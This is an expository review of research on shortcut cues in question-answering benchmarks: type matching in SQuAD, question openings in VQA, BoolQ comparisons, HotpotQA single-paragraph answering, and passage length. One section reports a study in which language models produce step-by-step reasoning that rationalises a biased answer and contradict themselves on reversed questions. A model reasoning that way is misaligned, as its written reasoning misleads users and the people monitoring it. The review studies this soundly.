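Strict type matching can identify the answer only when the passage contains a single candidate of the right type. Sugawara and colleagues checked 30 "easy" and 30 "hard" SQuAD questions by hand and found a single candidate for 7 of the easy questions and 3 of the hard ones. Weighting the two groups by their size gives about 21% for SQuAD as a whole, although with so few questions the true share could be anywhere from about a tenth to a third. Such questions were rarer in most of the other datasets.

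A question was "easy" if the system earned any credit from its first two words alone, or if the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. The remaining 15.7% of SQuAD's questions were "hard", and the system's F1 on them was only 45.2. Sugawara and colleagues take this as a sign that the overall score overestimates the system's ability. But the comparison exaggerates the effect, because they used the same system to filter out easy questions and to measure how hard the rest were.

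### What happens when a second candidate appears

AddSent resembles the bakery example with its second date, because the added sentence usually contains another phrase of the right type. In the easy sample, 2 out of 30 AddSent questions had a single candidate, compared with 7 out of 30 in SQuAD, and the system's F1 was almost 27 points lower on AddSent. Type matching alone would produce such a drop, but so would lexical overlap, since the added sentences also imitate the wording of the question.

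In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each question word contributed to a SQuAD system's answer. They used integrated gradients, a method that moves the input gradually from an empty question to the real one and adds up each word's effect along the way. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" to the passage changed the answer, but adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not. Both sentences add a person, so a system that used only type matching should have been equally vulnerable to both. This system's answer evidently also depended on "Melfi", but too little on the difference between a count and a mayor.

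The same pattern appeared in a sample of 1,000 added sentences. They fooled the system 37% of the time when they lacked a noun or adjective important to its answer, and 60% of the time otherwise. This fits the combination Weissenborn and colleagues described better than it fits type matching alone.

### Deleting words until the answer changes

Truncation always keeps the beginning of a question. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, instead let the model's own behaviour determine which words to keep. They defined the importance of a word x_i in a question x as

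f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here f is the model's probability for its original answer y, and x₋ᵢ is the question without its i-th word. Starting from the full question, they repeatedly deleted a word of low importance, as long as the model still picked the same stretch of the passage. They also tried several orders of deletion to find the shortest question that kept the same answer.

The reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.27 words, down from about twelve. People could make little sense of them. On 200 questions that the model had answered correctly, crowdworkers' F1 fell from 80.58 with the full question to 31.72 with the reduced one.

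Type matching explains only some of these cases. When Feng and colleagues cut a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl to "Where did practice Super?", the model still answered Stanford University. Its confidence in the start of the answer was still 0.93, and it fell to 0.40 only when they removed "Where". But the passage also gives the Panthers' practice site, so looking for a place to practise was not enough to identify the answer. They also reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91, although "did" doesn't indicate any type of answer.

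Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. The model was never trained to be unsure when a question is nonsense, so its answer to a nonsensical question is weak evidence of how it answers a real one. They then trained the model further to be uncertain about the reduced questions. The average length of a question after deletion rose to 4.97 words, while accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 77.41 to 78.03. If the model's score had depended on answering from two words, this training should have lowered it.

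The method also searches for the words that preserve each answer, so its test is much easier to pass than a fixed cut. When a fixed cut left two words chosen only by position, Sugawara and colleagues' system kept about a third of its F1 on SQuAD. *Pathologies* shows that models can be insensitive to missing words, but not that two words usually contain enough information to answer. *How much should you ask?* (2018) has a similar limitation. It reports that models still answer correctly when only a question's keywords remain, without any grammar. A system needs those keywords for lexical overlap, so this result is weak evidence about question words.

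All of these experiments used networks trained mainly on the dataset being tested. A current language model might answer a truncated question from memory or point out that the question is incomplete, and neither response would show whether it uses type matching. Researchers could avoid both problems by asking the full question about a passage on invented people, then comparing the model's accuracy on versions of the passage with one date and with two. If accuracy falls when the second date is added, the model was probably relying on there being only one.

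### Yes/no questions

Yes/no questions, such as those that open with "is" or "did", don't ask for a phrase from the passage, so type matching can't solve them. The opening word could still be a spurious cue, for example if the answer to "did" questions were "yes" more often than the answer to "can" questions.

BoolQ is a natural place to look for such a cue, because Clark and colleagues selected its queries by their first word. The thirteen words were "did", "do", "does", "is", "are", "was", "were", "have", "has", "can", "could", "will" and "would". They published yes rates by topic and by kind of information but not by opening word, though anyone with the dataset could calculate these. The training set has about 9,400 questions, or roughly 720 per opening word on average. The yes rate for a word with 720 questions would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and rates for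 rarer words would be less certain.

Such a cue could probably raise accuracy only slightly, because the question-only BERT model, whose input included the opening word, beat the majority baseline by 2.3 points. Like the topic, the cue could still affect a model's probabilities.

### Question openings and pictures

In visual question answering, where a system answers questions about an image, the opening of a question often predicts a specific answer. VQA, the main dataset, has about 614,000 questions on 204,000 images. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, list some of the patterns:

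| Opening | Frequent answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| What sport is | tennis | 41% |
| How many | 2 | 39% |
| Do you see a | yes | 87% |
| Is there a clock | yes | 98% |
| Is the man standing | no | 69% |

"What sport is" limits the answer to a sport, but nothing in its meaning favours tennis. The yes/no openings are even more one-sided, probably because the question writers were looking at the picture. People would rarely ask whether there is a clock tower unless they could see one. BoolQ's questions came from people who didn't know the answer, which is a reason to expect weaker patterns there. The longer openings in the table also include part of the question's content, so a single word such as "is" would predict the answer less well in VQA too.

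Mudrakarta and colleagues found that a VQA system relied heavily on these openings. Asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, it correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were and how fast the bricks were speaking. When the researchers replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun such as "tweet" or "childhood", the system repeated its answer for 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right. The words that influenced its answers most were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The researchers suspect that the system used these words to determine the type of answer, then chose among the few answers of that type that it could give for the image.

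Mudrakarta and colleagues found that a visual question-answering system kept more than half of its accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions. But the word "color" added little, because the system kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all. Its normal accuracy was 61.1%, so it scored about 27% with empty questions and a little over 30% with "color". Always answering "yes" scores 27.38% on VQA, according to Goyal and colleagues. Mudrakarta and colleagues concluded from the empty-question result that the system relies largely on the image, but a system that used neither the question nor the image could have reached the same score.

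### Balancing the pictures

Even if all answers were equally common across the dataset, a system could still learn that "tennis" goes with "What sport is". For the image to matter, the same question needs different answers for different images. Goyal and colleagues therefore showed crowdworkers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to the original. The workers chose an image for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image.

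This produced VQA v2, with about 1.1 million pairs of questions and images. It isn't perfectly balanced, because workers couldn't find a suitable image for 22% of the original questions (for example, when every banana in the selection was yellow), and for about 9% the most common new answer was the same as the old one. Still, the average entropy of the answers for each type of question, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose by 56%.

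The next table gives Goyal and colleagues' accuracy scores. MCB was the system that had won the 2016 VQA competition.

| System | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 43.01 |
| MCB, question and image | 60.36 | 54.22 | 59.14 |

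Testing on the balanced data lowered MCB's score by 6.1 points and the question-only system's by 6.8. The question-only system receives no images, so its loss can't come from the new images being harder to interpret. MCB's similar loss suggests that it had gained about as much from predictable answers. MCB's lead over the question-only system was 12.2 points on the original data and 16.1 after training on the balanced data. Part of that increase came from the balanced set being about twice as large, but the lead was still 14.6 points with a balanced training set of the original size.

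### Changing the common answers

Even in VQA v2, the answers that are common for a given question opening in the training set are also common in the test set, so memorising them still improves a model's score. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) re-split the data to remove this advantage. They grouped questions with the same opening and answer, then put each group entirely into either the training set or the test set. In VQA-CP v1, their re-split of the original VQA, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

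The table shows the results for VQA v2 and its rearranged version, VQA-CP v2. SAN is another system that uses both the question and the image.

| System | All questions, v2 | All questions, CP v2 | Yes/no, v2 | Yes/no, CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening | 32.06 | 8.76 | 64.42 | 19.36 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 67.95 | 35.09 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 68.89 | 38.35 |
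| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 77.91 | 41.01 |

The yes/no scores are the clearest evidence in this section that systems use a cue and that it distorts their scores. Random guessing between "yes" and "no" would be right about half the time. MCB scored only 41.01, so something it had learned in training made it more likely to answer wrongly.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. When an image is unclear, it is reasonable to favour the answer that has usually been right, just as a model trained on DaNetQA might reasonably treat questions about war and history differently. VQA-CP penalises this too, because it reverses the usual pattern instead of removing it. The reversal can also be exploited. If all the training questions with a certain yes/no opening have the answer "yes", nearly all the test questions with that opening will have the answer "no", and a system that knew this could do well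 by answering the opposite without looking at the image. A good score on VQA-CP is therefore convincing only if the method's designers didn't exploit how the test was made.

### Knowing the type and knowing the answer

Working out what type of answer a question asks for is a separate task. *IG2* (2024), a paper on measuring which parts of an input a model relies on, uses a dataset that sorts questions into six classes, such as location and person. "Where did guinea pigs originate?" belongs in the location class, and a system that learns this from "where" has learned something true about English. Older question-answering systems often had an explicit rule for identifying the answer type. When Sugawara and colleagues labelled the skills that each question required, they assumed that any reader would already know the type.

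A model can also learn the wrong cues for an answer type. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) examined a model that classified questions about tables. The model used "how many" as a cue for a numerical answer, which is reasonable, but it also used the name "charles" as a cue for a yes/no question. By Eisenstein's test, using "charles" is a fault even if it works on the dataset, because replacing it with another name wouldn't change the type of answer.

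Agrawal and colleagues also distinguish what a system should recognise in the image from what it could plausibly answer. To answer "What color is the dog?", a system has to look at the dog and name a colour. A system that learns from many such questions that dogs are usually white has confused the two. They built a model, GVQA, to separate them. One component receives the question without its opening, finds the dog and recognises features such as "black" and "furry". Another uses the whole question to predict that the answer should be a colour. The model then answers "black", the recognised feature that is a colour.

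GVQA, which was based on SAN, did significantly better than SAN on both versions of VQA-CP. GVQA still used a question's opening words to determine the type of answer, which suggests that SAN was more likely misled by linking those words to a particular answer, such as "white", than by linking them to a type of answer.

The favourite answer is less of a concern in a reading benchmark, because the system has to copy its answer from a passage that changes from question to question. A reading benchmark is weak when the passage contains only one candidate of the kind the question word calls for, as in the earlier question about who founded the company. Including a plausible second candidate in the passage removes this weakness.

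## Comparison questions

Type matching works best when a passage contains only one candidate answer, but many comparison questions name two. The answer to "Which is older, the bakery or the mill?" must be one of the two, so a system can pick a name at random and be right half the time. Other comparison questions call for a yes or no. The possible gain from guessing depends on the question's form.

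### Three forms of comparison

| Form | Best guess without reading | Correct answer after swapping X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Is X the same as Y? | Whichever of "yes" and "no" is more common for this form | Stays the same |
| Which is older, X or Y? | Either name, right about half the time | Stays the same |
| Is X larger than Y? | "Yes" or "no", right for exactly one question of a reversed pair | Changes |

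Guessing the answer to "Is X the same as Y?" from the question's form beats the majority baseline only if questions of that form have one answer unusually often. In a "which" question, the order of the names could be a cue, for example if question writers tended to put the correct name first. A model that relies on the order will pick a different name when the order changes.

A reversed pair of questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", has one "yes" and one "no" answer unless X and Y are equal. A dataset made of such pairs therefore has a balanced answer prior. A model that ignores the order of the names gives the same answer to both questions, so it scores 50% but never answers both correctly.

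### "Is X the same as Y" in BoolQ

Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the first form while looking for undiscovered cues in BoolQ. Their method, training-feature attribution, traces a model's answer back to particular words in its training data. It first scores each training example's influence on the answer by estimating how much the answer would change if the example counted for more in training. It then measures how much each word in an influential example contributes to that score.

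In symbols, let z_t be a test example and let x_i be a training input with the label y_i. If I(z_t, x_i, y_i) is the influence score, the importance of the words in x_i comes from the gradient

∇_{x_i} I(z_t, x_i, y_i)

This is the rate at which the influence changes as the numbers representing each word change. Researchers can display the result by highlighting the important words in the training example. Another version of the method takes the most and least influential examples for a test question and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart by their words. The words with the highest weights are most typical of influential examples.

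Pezeshkpour and colleagues first checked whether the method could find known cues. The gradient version they later chose for BoolQ ranked a number among the five most important words in 98% of cases for film reviews that contain a rating such as 8/10. It did less well on lexical overlap in MNLI, where the most important word in the training example occurred in both sentences 37.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a randomly chosen word. Lexical overlap and "Is X the same as Y?" are both abstract patterns, so the MNLI result is the better guide to the method's reliability here.

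In a user study, nine graduate students looked for cues that the researchers had planted in film reviews. They found 47.0% of the cues with training-feature attribution, 31.6% when they saw only the important words in the test review, and 3.7% when they saw influential training reviews without highlighting.

For BoolQ, the researchers trained BERT on about 8,000 questions, and it reached 77.5% accuracy on the development set. They then read the training examples that had most influenced its wrong answers and noticed that these often had the same form as the test question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential example was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?" For each test question containing "same", they then trained the simple classifier on the ten most and ten least influential examples. "Same" was among the ten highest-weighted words for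 half of these questions.

This shows that the model connects questions with similar wording, which any model that learns from examples might do. It doesn't show that the model misuses the wording, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues also reworded every test question of the form "Is X the same as Y?" in two ways:

- "Is X and Y the same?" has the same meaning, so no answers should change. The model changed 10% of its answers.
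- "Is X different from Y?" has the opposite meaning, so all the answers should change. The model changed only 23%.

They conclude that the model might be using the form of the question in a way that doesn't follow its meaning.

The 10% is weak evidence for this. A model that depended on the exact phrase "the same as" should have changed many answers when the phrase was removed, but this one kept 90% of them. The new wording is also ungrammatical, and any rewording can change an answer when a model is nearly undecided. To interpret the 10%, we would need to know how many answers change when other BoolQ questions are reworded to a similarly small degree.

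The 23% figure is more informative because it limits how accurate the model could have been. For the other 77% of the questions, the model gave the same answer to two versions with opposite meanings, so it got exactly one of them right. Even if it answered both versions of the remaining 23% correctly, its average accuracy over the two wordings was at most (0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 2)/2, or 61.5%, compared with 77.5% on ordinary BoolQ questions.

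The model clearly failed to take account of "different", but this could have happened for several reasons:

- It may have answered mainly from the passage. Clark and colleagues' passage-only model reached 66.74% on BoolQ, and a model that ignored the question entirely would never change its answer.
- It may have recognised that the question compares two things without learning that "same" and "different" call for opposite answers. This would also explain why training examples with "same" were so influential.
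- It may have leaned towards "yes", BoolQ's more common answer, whenever it was unsure.

Checking whether the unchanged answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no" would help to separate these explanations. If nearly all of them were "yes", for instance, a bias towards "yes" would be the most likely explanation. Removing the passage or replacing it with an unrelated one would show how much the model's answers depended on it.

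Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't report how many questions they reworded. If they rounded both percentages to whole numbers, there must have been at least 30. With 30 questions, 3 changed in the 10% result and 7 in the 23% result. The true rate behind the 23% could then plausibly be from 12% to 41%, still far below 100%, and the rate behind the 10% could be from about 4% to 25%.

The form "Is X the same as Y?" doesn't correlate with either answer in BoolQ, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. The result is therefore good evidence that the model ignored an important word, but not that the form is a spurious cue in BoolQ.

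### Answering HotpotQA from one paragraph

Comparison questions make up a much larger part of HotpotQA, up to 21% of the development set according to Jiang and Bansal (2019) in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*. Most of the rest are bridge questions, which connect two paragraphs through an entity that the question doesn't name, such as Andrew Wood in the question about Mother Love Bone. Both kinds are meant to require two paragraphs.

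Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested this with a BERT model that can't combine paragraphs. It reads the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately and scores four possibilities: a phrase from the paragraph, "yes", "no" or no answer. It then answers from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score. It reached an F1 of 67.08, compared with 69.76 for the best system on their list, which could use all the paragraphs.

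To see which comparison questions the model could answer, Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules:

| Type | Example | Share of comparison questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively? | 45% | 54.46 |
| May need both | Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines? | 36% | 56.16 |
| Needs only one | Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers? | 17% | 70.54 |

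The rules couldn't classify the remaining 2%. The average of the three scores, weighted by group size, is about 58. If comparison questions are 21% of the total, the model must have scored about 70 on bridge questions to reach 67.08 overall.

The two averages make the model's performance on the two kinds of question look more similar than it was. Most comparison questions have two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50, and the model did only slightly better. Guessing would score almost nothing on bridge questions, where the answer can be any phrase in ten paragraphs. People could also answer bridge questions with less text than intended. In a sample of 200, their F1 was 87.37 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two relevant ones.

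Guessing on just the comparison questions would add about ten points to a system's overall HotpotQA score, which matters for any evaluation that combines the two kinds of question. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) still uses the dataset, and reports an exact-match score of 69.0% when the answering model receives no explanation. A strong model probably doesn't guess its comparison answers, but only a separate score for those questions could show this.

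The single-paragraph model's near-chance scores also don't prove that one paragraph is useless for most comparisons. Suppose the answer to half of the questions like "Are X and Y both magazines?" is "yes", and in the rest exactly one of the two is a magazine. A reader who sees one of the two paragraphs at random and answers "yes" only if it describes a magazine will be right on all the "yes" questions and half of the "no" questions, or 75% overall. Min and colleagues' model scored 56.16 on questions of this type, so it probably missed much of the useful information in a single paragraph.

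A single paragraph can help even in the group that is supposed to need both. A reader who learns that Conan Doyle was born in 1859 and knows nothing about Lively would sensibly choose Conan Doyle. The rules put every numerical comparison in this group, so they probably understate how often one paragraph gives a useful hint.

### How naming both candidates changes the shortcut

Because the question about Roth and Childers names both candidates, a reader may be able to answer it without seeing Childers's paragraph. If Roth's paragraph shows that he wasn't from England, the answer must be Childers.

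Distractor paragraphs also matter less when the question names the candidates. Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions by hand and found that a reader could answer 35 of them from one paragraph because the distractors contained no good alternative. One asks which government position was held by the woman who played a certain film role. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so the reader doesn't need to know who played the role. Adding a paragraph about a second such actress would remove this shortcut. Adding one about a third author would not make the question about Conan Doyle and Lively harder in the same way, because the reader already knows which two people to compare.

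To find harder distractors automatically, Min and colleagues retrieved 50 Wikipedia paragraphs resembling each question and kept the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, then rose to 60.10 after they retrained it with distractors chosen in the same way. Because the model still couldn't combine paragraphs, the partial recovery suggests that it had learned to handle the new distractors without doing so. The paper doesn't give separate scores for comparison questions, but the fall should come mostly from bridge questions.

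Jiang and Bansal built misleading documents specifically for bridge questions. One question requires finding the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked (Tata Consultancy Services) and then the city where it has its headquarters (Mumbai). Only one of the original paragraphs mentions a headquarters, so a system can answer without identifying the company. The researchers copied this paragraph, changed Mumbai to Delhi and replaced the company's name with an unrelated one. The correct answer is still Mumbai, but a system that looks only for a headquarters now has two candidates.

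They read 50 bridge questions and found shortcuts of this kind in 26. Adding the misleading documents lowered a standard model's exact-match score from 42.32 to 26.67. Another version of the model had also learned to mark the supporting sentences, and 96.3% of its new wrong answers included text from a misleading document. This is strong evidence that the model had relied on the shortcut.

Jiang and Bansal left the comparison questions unchanged, so the whole drop of 15.65 points came from the other 79% or so of the questions, on which the model must have lost about 20 points. They left the comparisons alone because Wikipedia rarely contains a sentence that makes the comparison directly, such as "Leo is one year older than Kate". This rules out one shortcut, but a model could still guess between the two names or eliminate one of them. Their result supports a claim about bridge questions but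 doesn't show that comparison questions are free of shortcuts.

A multiple-choice format can make the two names an even stronger cue. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by listing each correct answer with nine entities drawn at random from the documents. A model that saw only the questions and options scored 68.01%. Two models that also saw the documents scored 70.01% and 68.75%, so the documents hardly helped.

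The correct answer to a "which" comparison question is one of the two names in the question. If the other name is not among the nine random entities, a model can find the answer by picking the only option that the question mentions. But comparison questions are only about a fifth of HotpotQA, so most of the 68.01% must come from other questions, where the model could have used the expected type of answer to choose.

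Chen and Durrett also tested models that score each sentence separately and pick the one most likely to contain the answer. On the ordinary HotpotQA, the better of two such models picked a sentence containing the answer 57.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. Chen and Durrett conclude that more than half of the questions don't require combining sentences. The score probably overstates what the model can do on comparison questions. A sentence can contain the name "Arthur Conan Doyle" without giving any reason to choose him over Lively, and a model that picked a sentence about either of them would be right about half the time. Chen and Durrett don't report comparison questions separately, so we can't tell how often this happened.

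### Reversed pairs

Reversed pairs let researchers test whether a model's answers are consistent without using a passage. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) built 4,834 such pairs from facts about subjects such as books, films, people and places. They chose fairly obscure items, then used a language model to filter out ambiguous questions and those whose reversal didn't have the opposite answer. They told the models to reason step by step before answering, and collected ten responses to each question.

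One pair of questions compares the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 responses. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200. Its reasoning on the first question was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. In many of the wrong responses to the second, its reasoning was instead that the places are too far apart for "south of" to mean anything.

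Arcuschin and colleagues call a pair unfaithful if the reasoning seems to justify an answer that the model was already inclined to give. They don't count every contradictory pair. Let p be the share of "yes" responses to the question whose correct answer is "yes", and q the share of "yes" responses to its reversal. The model's accuracy is p on one question and 1 − q on the other, so the difference is

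|p − (1 − q)| = |p + q − 1|

A pair counts only if this difference is at least 0.5, so at least 15 of the 20 responses must give the same answer. In the example, p is 0.37 and q is 0.01, so the difference is 0.62. The model must also lean towards "yes" or "no" by at least five percentage points across all questions of that kind, such as those asking which place is further south, and its errors on the pair must lean the same way. A model that answered "yes" and "no" at random would often contradict itself, but few of its pairs would meet these conditions.

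| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
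| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

The higher rates seem reliable. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% when the researchers varied the randomness of its responses, and was 12.81% when they allowed "N/A" as an answer. On a separate set of 2,650 pairs of places, chosen to make directions such as "south of" less ambiguous, its rate was 9.06%.

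The low rates are harder to interpret. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter and judged about 2% still ambiguous. Nine of the sixteen rates in the table are below 2%, so ambiguous questions could in principle account for all the unfaithful pairs behind those rates. Earlier rounds of filtering had already lowered the rates from a range of 3.2% to 19.6% to the range in the table. The researchers also used oversampling to test whether the unfaithful pairs were due to chance, though this doesn't address ambiguity. When they collected 100 responses per question from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

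Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 0.04% is also low partly because the model sometimes gave no clear answer. With up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, it gave at least one response without a clear answer for 27.1% of the questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose to 0.25%. Most of the pairs that were unfaithful with the longer limit had at least one response without a clear answer with the shorter limit.

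Every kind of question has as many "yes" as "no" answers, so the leaning in these results comes from the model and not from a spurious cue in the data. Like the response biases described earlier, it is a property of the model, and it varies with the property being compared and the direction of the comparison. Arcuschin and colleagues found traces of it in Llama 3.3 70B before the model began to reason. A linear predictor that used the model's internal activations while it processed the prompt explained about 67% of the variation in how often the model answered "yes" to different kinds of question. They tested the predictor on properties it had not been trained on, which makes the result more convincing. But the 67% is the best result from many layers and positions in the prompt, so it is probably somewhat too high.

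The wording could also affect which facts a model recalls. It might recall a film's release date correctly when the film comes first in the question and incorrectly when it comes second, then reason correctly from each date. Its contradictory answers would come from unreliable recall instead of a bias toward "yes" or "no". To test this, Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning in unfaithful pairs. For the typical model, about 18% of the pairs had a change of argument but no biased change in the facts, and differences in recall can't explain those pairs. In another 52%, only the facts changed.

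They suspect that models also choose facts to fit an answer, since the facts tend to be right for one question and wrong for its reversal. But their conditions select pairs in which the model does much better on one question than the other, so this pattern would be common in the sample even if wording only affected recall. The argument for a bias towards an answer is therefore stronger for the 18% than for the 52%.

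All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the rates for newer ones may differ. The 2026 version of the paper cites a training method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that uses similar reversed questions. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, the method raised the accuracy of monitoring a model through its written reasoning by 35 percentage points. This accuracy is a different measure from how often a model contradicts itself on reversed pairs.

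## Passage length and the place of the answer

When a model scores 90% on short passages and 80% on long ones, it is tempting to say that it is biased by length. But people use the phrase "length effect" for four different things:

- Length can correlate with the correct answer. In an invented yes/no dataset, 70% of the questions with long passages might have the answer "yes", compared with 55% of those with short passages.
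- Length can make a question harder. A reader is more likely to miss a date in ten pages than in one paragraph.
- Length can stand in for something else. Long passages tend to contain more dates, so a system that answers every "when" question with a random date does worse on them.
- Length can shift which answer a model prefers. A model may say "no" more often when the input is long, whatever the correct answer is.

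Length is a spurious cue only if it correlates with the correct answer. The other effects can lower a score even when the dataset has no such correlation.

### Does length predict the answer?

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, list passage length in BoolQ as a potential spurious feature, along with the question word, lexical overlap and the form "is X the same as Y". They credit earlier work by Pezeshkpour and colleagues and by Shinoda and colleagues, but the former's finding was about the comparison form, and the latter studied extractive and multiple-choice questions. Si and colleagues' experiment doesn't need passage length to correlate with the answer in BoolQ, because they chose the examples in their prompts so that length always predicted the answer.

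Clark and colleagues report that BoolQ's passages average 108 tokens (words and punctuation marks), but they did not publish yes rates by passage length, so we can't tell from this whether long and short passages have different yes rates. To check, we could split the 9,400 training questions into two halves, one with shorter passages and one with longer passages. The difference between the two yes rates would have a standard error of about one percentage point, so a gap of three points or more would be hard to attribute to chance.

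A correlation between passage length and a yes/no answer could go in either direction. Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of questions by the inference they require. In 11.8% of cases, the passage settles the question with an example or counterexample. For instance, a passage that mentions three nuclear power plants in Michigan is enough to answer "yes" when the question is whether there are any. A longer passage has more room for such a mention. In another 6.6%, the reader has to notice what the passage leaves out. One of these questions asks whether the speed skater Bonnie Blair's daughter made the Olympic team. The passage describes her racing at the Olympic trials and would surely have mentioned it if she had qualified, so the answer is "no". The omission is stronger evidence when the passage says more about her career, so a model could arguably be right to treat length as evidence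 for "no" in such cases.

Length cues are better established in text that someone wrote with an answer in mind. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found that neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be longer than entailed ones, because a crowdworker can produce an entailed sentence by dropping words from the premise, while a neutral one usually needs a new detail. Correct options in multiple-choice questions can also be longer, because an exam writer may need extra words to make them strictly true. We can test for this by picking the longest option for every question and comparing the score with chance, which is 25% for RACE.

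BoolQ's passages don't have this problem, because Wikipedia's editors wrote them without seeing the questions. Length could still correlate with the answer because of how annotators chose passages or how questions were filtered, but I expect the correlation to be weaker than in SNLI. As with the topic cue, predicting the answer from length would beat the majority baseline only if "no" were more common than "yes" at some lengths.

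### When long passages are only harder

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) looked for an effect of length on HotpotQA. They wanted to teach people when to rely on a model's answers, so they searched for groups of questions on which a strong model, SAE-large, often failed. They removed the yes/no questions, which left 6,947 of the 7,405 development questions, and gave the model only the two relevant paragraphs.

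The model's overall F1 was 82.75, with no significant difference between shorter and longer passages. F1 was higher for the longest passages, but there were too few of them to draw a conclusion. The number of sentences a reader needs to find the answer made no real difference either. The analysis could detect some differences, since "why" and "how" questions stood out, and the model did worse on a group of questions with endings such as "have in common".

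Adding the eight distractor paragraphs made the input much longer but lowered SAE-large's F1 by only about three points, to 79.62. But SAE-large first selects the paragraphs that look relevant and answers from those. The component that answers the question receives little of the added text, so the small drop is mainly evidence that the selection works.

Even a large drop in accuracy on long passages would not have shown that the model used a shortcut, because longer passages are harder for a careful reader too. Equal accuracy at all lengths wouldn't rule out a length cue either. In extractive questions, the length of a passage can't identify which phrase is the answer. A length cue would matter most in yes/no questions, which Mozannar and colleagues left out.

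For yes/no questions, it helps to look at the two answers separately. The table shows two invented models on a balanced dataset.

| Model | Short passage, "yes" correct | Short passage, "no" correct | Long passage, "yes" correct | Long passage, "no" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds long passages harder | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Leans towards "yes" on long passages and "no" on short ones | 80% | 100% | 95% | 65% |

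Both models score 90% on short passages and 80% on long ones, so a chart of accuracy by length would look the same for both. Length affects only the second model's choice between "yes" and "no". To find out whether it learned this from the dataset, we would have to check whether the training examples show the same pattern, then retrain the model on examples without it.

### Candidate answers and answer position

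A system that relies on type matching can also seem to have trouble with long passages when the cause is the number of candidate answers. On a "when" question, adding ten sentences without a date wouldn't hurt it, but adding one short sentence with a date would.

Answer position is harder to separate from length. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the answer is always in the same part of the passage. They trained three models on only the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answer is in the first sentence, about a third of the training set. They tested the models on SQuAD's full development set, where about two thirds of the answers come after the first sentence.

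The table gives the F1 scores. BiDAF is an older recurrent network, and XLNet is a language model that represents the relative positions of words.

| Training examples | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample of 28,263 | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| Answer always in the first sentence | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| Same questions, passages cut to the first sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
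| Same questions, sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

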